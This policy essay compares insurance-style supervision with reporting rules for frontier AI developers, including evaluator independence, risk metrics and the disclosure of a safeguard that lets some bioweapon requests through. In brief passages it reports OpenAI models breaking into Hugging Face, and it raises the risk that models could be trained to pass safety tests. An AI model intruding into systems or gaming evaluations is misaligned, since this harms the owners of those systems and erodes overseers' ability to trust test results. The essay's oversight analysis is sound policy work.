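In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a supervisor of this kind. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, question employees and observe meetings. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

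Wills acknowledges several drawbacks. Companies can pay experts much more than governments can, officials may become too deferential to the industry, and their wide discretion can make it hard for a company to know how to comply. An authority that holds every developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for hackers. It could reduce this risk by reading the most dangerous material at the developers' offices instead of collecting copies, and by sending biological and cyber information only to the agencies that need it.

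This premise is therefore half true in the EU and mostly false in California, where a developer could submit a perfect copy of an ORSA report and no official would have a duty to review it or the power to investigate it properly.

### Checking one report against another

The AI Office could compare a developer's full Model Report with its published summary, if the developer publishes one. This would expose a company that reported a serious weakness to the Office and denied it in public, but not one that had misjudged the weakness from the start, because both reports would repeat the mistake. Insurance supervisors have the same problem when an insurer adopts the standard formula without thinking, but they have decades of claims data and many similar companies for comparison.

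Outside evaluators can supply independent evidence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that these evaluators test a company's systems directly, interview its staff and review its documents. An evaluator could then compare a written procedure with how employees say they work, and check both against how the system behaves.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to some of the relevant data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

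Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they assess. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to letting developers choose their own safety auditors because of the conflict of interest. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as a waiting period before an evaluator may work for a company it has assessed and a ban on payments that depend on the result. A supervisor could go further by choosing the evaluator and having the developer pay.

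### No common measure of risk

The biggest difference between the two industries is that AI has no equivalent of the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Current laws and voluntary commitments ask developers to assess their risks but mostly don't define how. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the result is qualitative descriptions and a variety of competing approaches.

Mehta proposes three numbers that could play a similar role to banks' capital ratios. One estimates how much damage a badly behaved model could do:

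$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". $C$ is the effective computing power used to train the model, $A$ is its autonomy and $R$ is its reach, the share of users and other systems it can affect. $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1, measured against the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. The other two numbers measure how thoroughly experts have tested the model and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

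Suppose a model has an autonomy score of 0.8, and another company then builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader. The first model's score drops to 0.4 and its ECAR halves, although it can do as much damage as before. An insurer's SCR, by contrast, doesn't fall just because a competitor takes more risk. Mehta sees an advantage in a scale that moves with the industry. Such a scale may suit a comparison between companies at one moment, but it makes ECAR a poor safety standard.

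The weights behind the testing score are also placeholders, according to Mehta. An hour of testing with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour through the public interface.

Regulators could partly address the problem by requiring every company to report the same facts in the same form, as they do with insurers through the quantitative templates. Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four disclosures, including the share of changes to the training process for frontier models that are reviewed by a human expert. If that share fell from 60% to 20% in a year, a regulator would have a specific change to ask about. Regulators could also run the same safety tests on every company's models, but they would have to keep the questions secret and change them often, because companies could otherwise train their models to pass.

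Until there is a common measure, an authority can compare a developer's report only with the developer's earlier reports and its own limits. Several developers have changed their limits without saying so.

### Harm to people who never signed a contract

When an insurer fails, most of the victims are customers who chose it, and it holds capital to pay them. AI can harm people who had no such choice. Bommasani and colleagues note that people can't meaningfully opt out of its effects on society.

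EU lawmakers chose the contents of the policyholder part by asking what matters to an average customer's decisions. That test would work badly for AI, because a bystander has no decision to make about the developer. A better test would be whether a fact could help people protect themselves or press their government to act. By that test, the number of serious incidents belongs in the public report, while the languages a model supports could go in the technical part.

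Better reporting can't settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers, acting on policyholders' behalf, set the 99.5% standard behind the SCR. AI developers mostly set their own limits for risks to strangers, and publishing a limit doesn't mean those strangers have consented to it. A public authority would have to set the limit, or at least approve it.

Compensation is a separate problem from reporting. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to assess the risks carefully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that such schemes struggle with harm that is widely spread, very rare or hard to trace to one company.

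### Risks that change within weeks

Copying the insurance timetable would be a mistake for frontier AI reporting. An insurer publishes its SFCR once a year, and its latest full RSR may be three years old, but an AI developer can give its internal agents new tools or permissions in an afternoon.

This is probably the easiest difference to design around, because insurers must already carry out an extra ORSA after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the way a company uses its internal models changes significantly. They also relay a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues that a report's length should depend on how much has changed. A company whose risks have barely changed could then mostly confirm its previous report, which would spare officials the kind of very long documents that the British insurance regulator got tired of.

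The weakness is that the developer would decide which changes count as significant, and might rush its reports if changes were frequent. Evaluators who work permanently at the company would notice some unreported changes. The law could also name a few triggers for a report, such as giving an agent unsupervised access to the systems that train its successor.

### Several authorities with partial powers

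A frontier developer sends different reports to authorities in the EU, California and soon New York, and each authority has only some of the powers of an insurance supervisor. In July 2026, neither of the US federal agencies that Mehta proposes should receive reports had the power to require them. An insurer that operates in several countries also deals with more than one authority, but EU law gives those authorities similar powers and lets them exchange confidential information.

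A common format, such as the one by Delaney and colleagues, would save developers work and let officials in different places compare reports on the same basis. But it wouldn't let California order a test or let the AI Office send its files to New York. To share files, governments would need agreements with equivalent secrecy guarantees, like those the Solvency II Directive requires for authorities outside the EU.

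A single world regulator isn't necessary. Mehta points out that banking doesn't have one. The Basel Committee sets standards, and national supervisors apply them. But those supervisors existed before the common standards, and most countries have no equivalent supervisor for AI.

### How a confidential report could empty the public one

Once an authority receives everything, a developer can argue that the public needs very little. The EU's Code leaves room for that argument, and so does the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, as long as companies decide what to publish. A company under pressure will tend to move bad news from the public report into the confidential one.

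Insurance law prevents the worst of this with a compulsory public list, parts of which no supervisor can let an insurer withhold.

A short equivalent list for AI could require every developer to publish whether a model exceeds the company's own risk limits, how many serious incidents the company has reported, which commitments in its framework have changed, and whether an outside evaluator has disputed its conclusions. None of these facts would help anyone build a weapon. Some would embarrass developers, who might not publish them voluntarily, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

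How much outside evaluators may publish also matters. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe four levels, from complete silence to a detailed report, and recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. They warn that saying only that a review took place can mislead, because readers may take it as evidence that the company passed.

### What to copy first

Copying the documents alone would change little in the EU, where the Model Report already resembles a confidential supervisory report. The most useful addition would be a regular report on the whole company, covering its finances, safety staff and internal audits.

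Lawmakers would do better to start with the rules that divide information between the reports. They could list what companies must publish, require them to send withheld material to an authority, and require the public report to note that something was withheld. Without a common measure of risk, they would need only an official who can keep the material confidential and judge whether the company's reason for withholding it is genuine. These rules would make a bad result harder to conceal, though they wouldn't make the company's own assessment accurate.

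A full supervisor would take longer to set up, since a government has to pass a law and hire people who could earn far more at the companies they supervise. If companies started filing confidential reports before anyone could use them, and treated this as an excuse to publish less, the reports could do more harm than good.

### A safeguard that fails three times in a thousand

A hypothetical developer has a safeguard meant to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. It tests the safeguard with 1,000 dangerous requests, and three get through, which exceeds the company's own limit of one in 1,000.

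The failure rate of 0.3% sounds small. It even looks better than the 0.5% chance that an insurer will lose more than its SCR in a year, but the two figures have nothing to do with each other. The insurance figure covers everything that could happen to the company in twelve months, while the safeguard's figure is for a single request, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

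$$1 - 0.997^n$$

which is 26% after 100 attempts and about 50% after 231.

The attempts probably aren't independent, though. If all three successful requests disguised the question in the same way, someone who knows that method might succeed nearly every time, while others might never succeed. The method is therefore the most important fact for a regulator to know, but it is also the most dangerous one to publish.

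If AI developers followed the insurance rules, the company might divide the information like this:

| | Self-assessment | Regulator's report | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | All 1,000 requests and answers | The result, the test design and all three failures | Three failures in 1,000, and the type of misuse |
| Cause | The exact requests and why they worked | A description of the method, with the exact requests available at the company's offices | Left out, with a notice |
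| Company's limit | One in 1,000, and how it chose this | One in 1,000, with the reasons | One in 1,000, and the fact that the safeguard missed it |
| Possible harm | Several estimates, and where staff disagree | Main estimate and assumptions | Short explanation in plain language |
| Response | The options and the board's decision | The decision, the deadline and evidence that the fix works | What the company changed, and the new test result |
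| Next model | Expected abilities and the extra safeguards it may need | The same | Left out |

The company uses the self-assessment to decide what to do. As with an ORSA, the best evidence that it took the exercise seriously would be a changed decision, such as the board delaying a release until engineers had added a second filter.

The regulator needs to see all three failures. Five random samples, the minimum under the EU's Code, would have only about a 1.5% chance of including even one of them if drawn from all 1,000 requests. If the samples missed them, the AI Office might have to rely on the company's own description.

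The regulator should also question the evidence for the fix. Suppose the company repeats the test with 1,000 new requests and none gets through. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still pass that test about 5% of the time. The company would need about 3,000 requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below its own limit of one in 1,000.

In the public report, the company couldn't write only that the safeguard blocked more than 99% of dangerous requests, because that would be true but would hide that the safeguard missed the company's own limit. Developers have more freedom under current voluntary practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets the company redact or summarise what it publishes about test results and safeguards to protect safety or intellectual property.

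The notice about the missing information could read:

> We have left out the method that got past this safeguard, because publishing it could help people misuse our models and those of other companies. The regulator has a full description and has agreed to the omission. An outside evaluator has read the description and considers it important to our conclusion about this risk.

The last sentence follows the recommendation by Charnock, Williams and colleagues that evaluators say whether an omission is material. Solvency II doesn't require a similar statement. The sentence would let readers know that they can't fully judge the company's conclusion for themselves, without giving them anything they could misuse.

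As in insurance, the public report would carry no notice about plans, such as those for the next model, because its list of contents wouldn't include them. Readers could still see from the list of contents for the regulator's report that it covers plans.

The developer's permission to withhold the method should end when the danger does, as an insurer's permission ends when its reason no longer applies. Before disclosing the method, the developer would have to fix its own model, warn competitors whose models might have the same weakness, and give them time to respond. If a competitor had already released its model's weights for anyone to download, it couldn't fix the copies people had made, and the method might have to stay secret for years.
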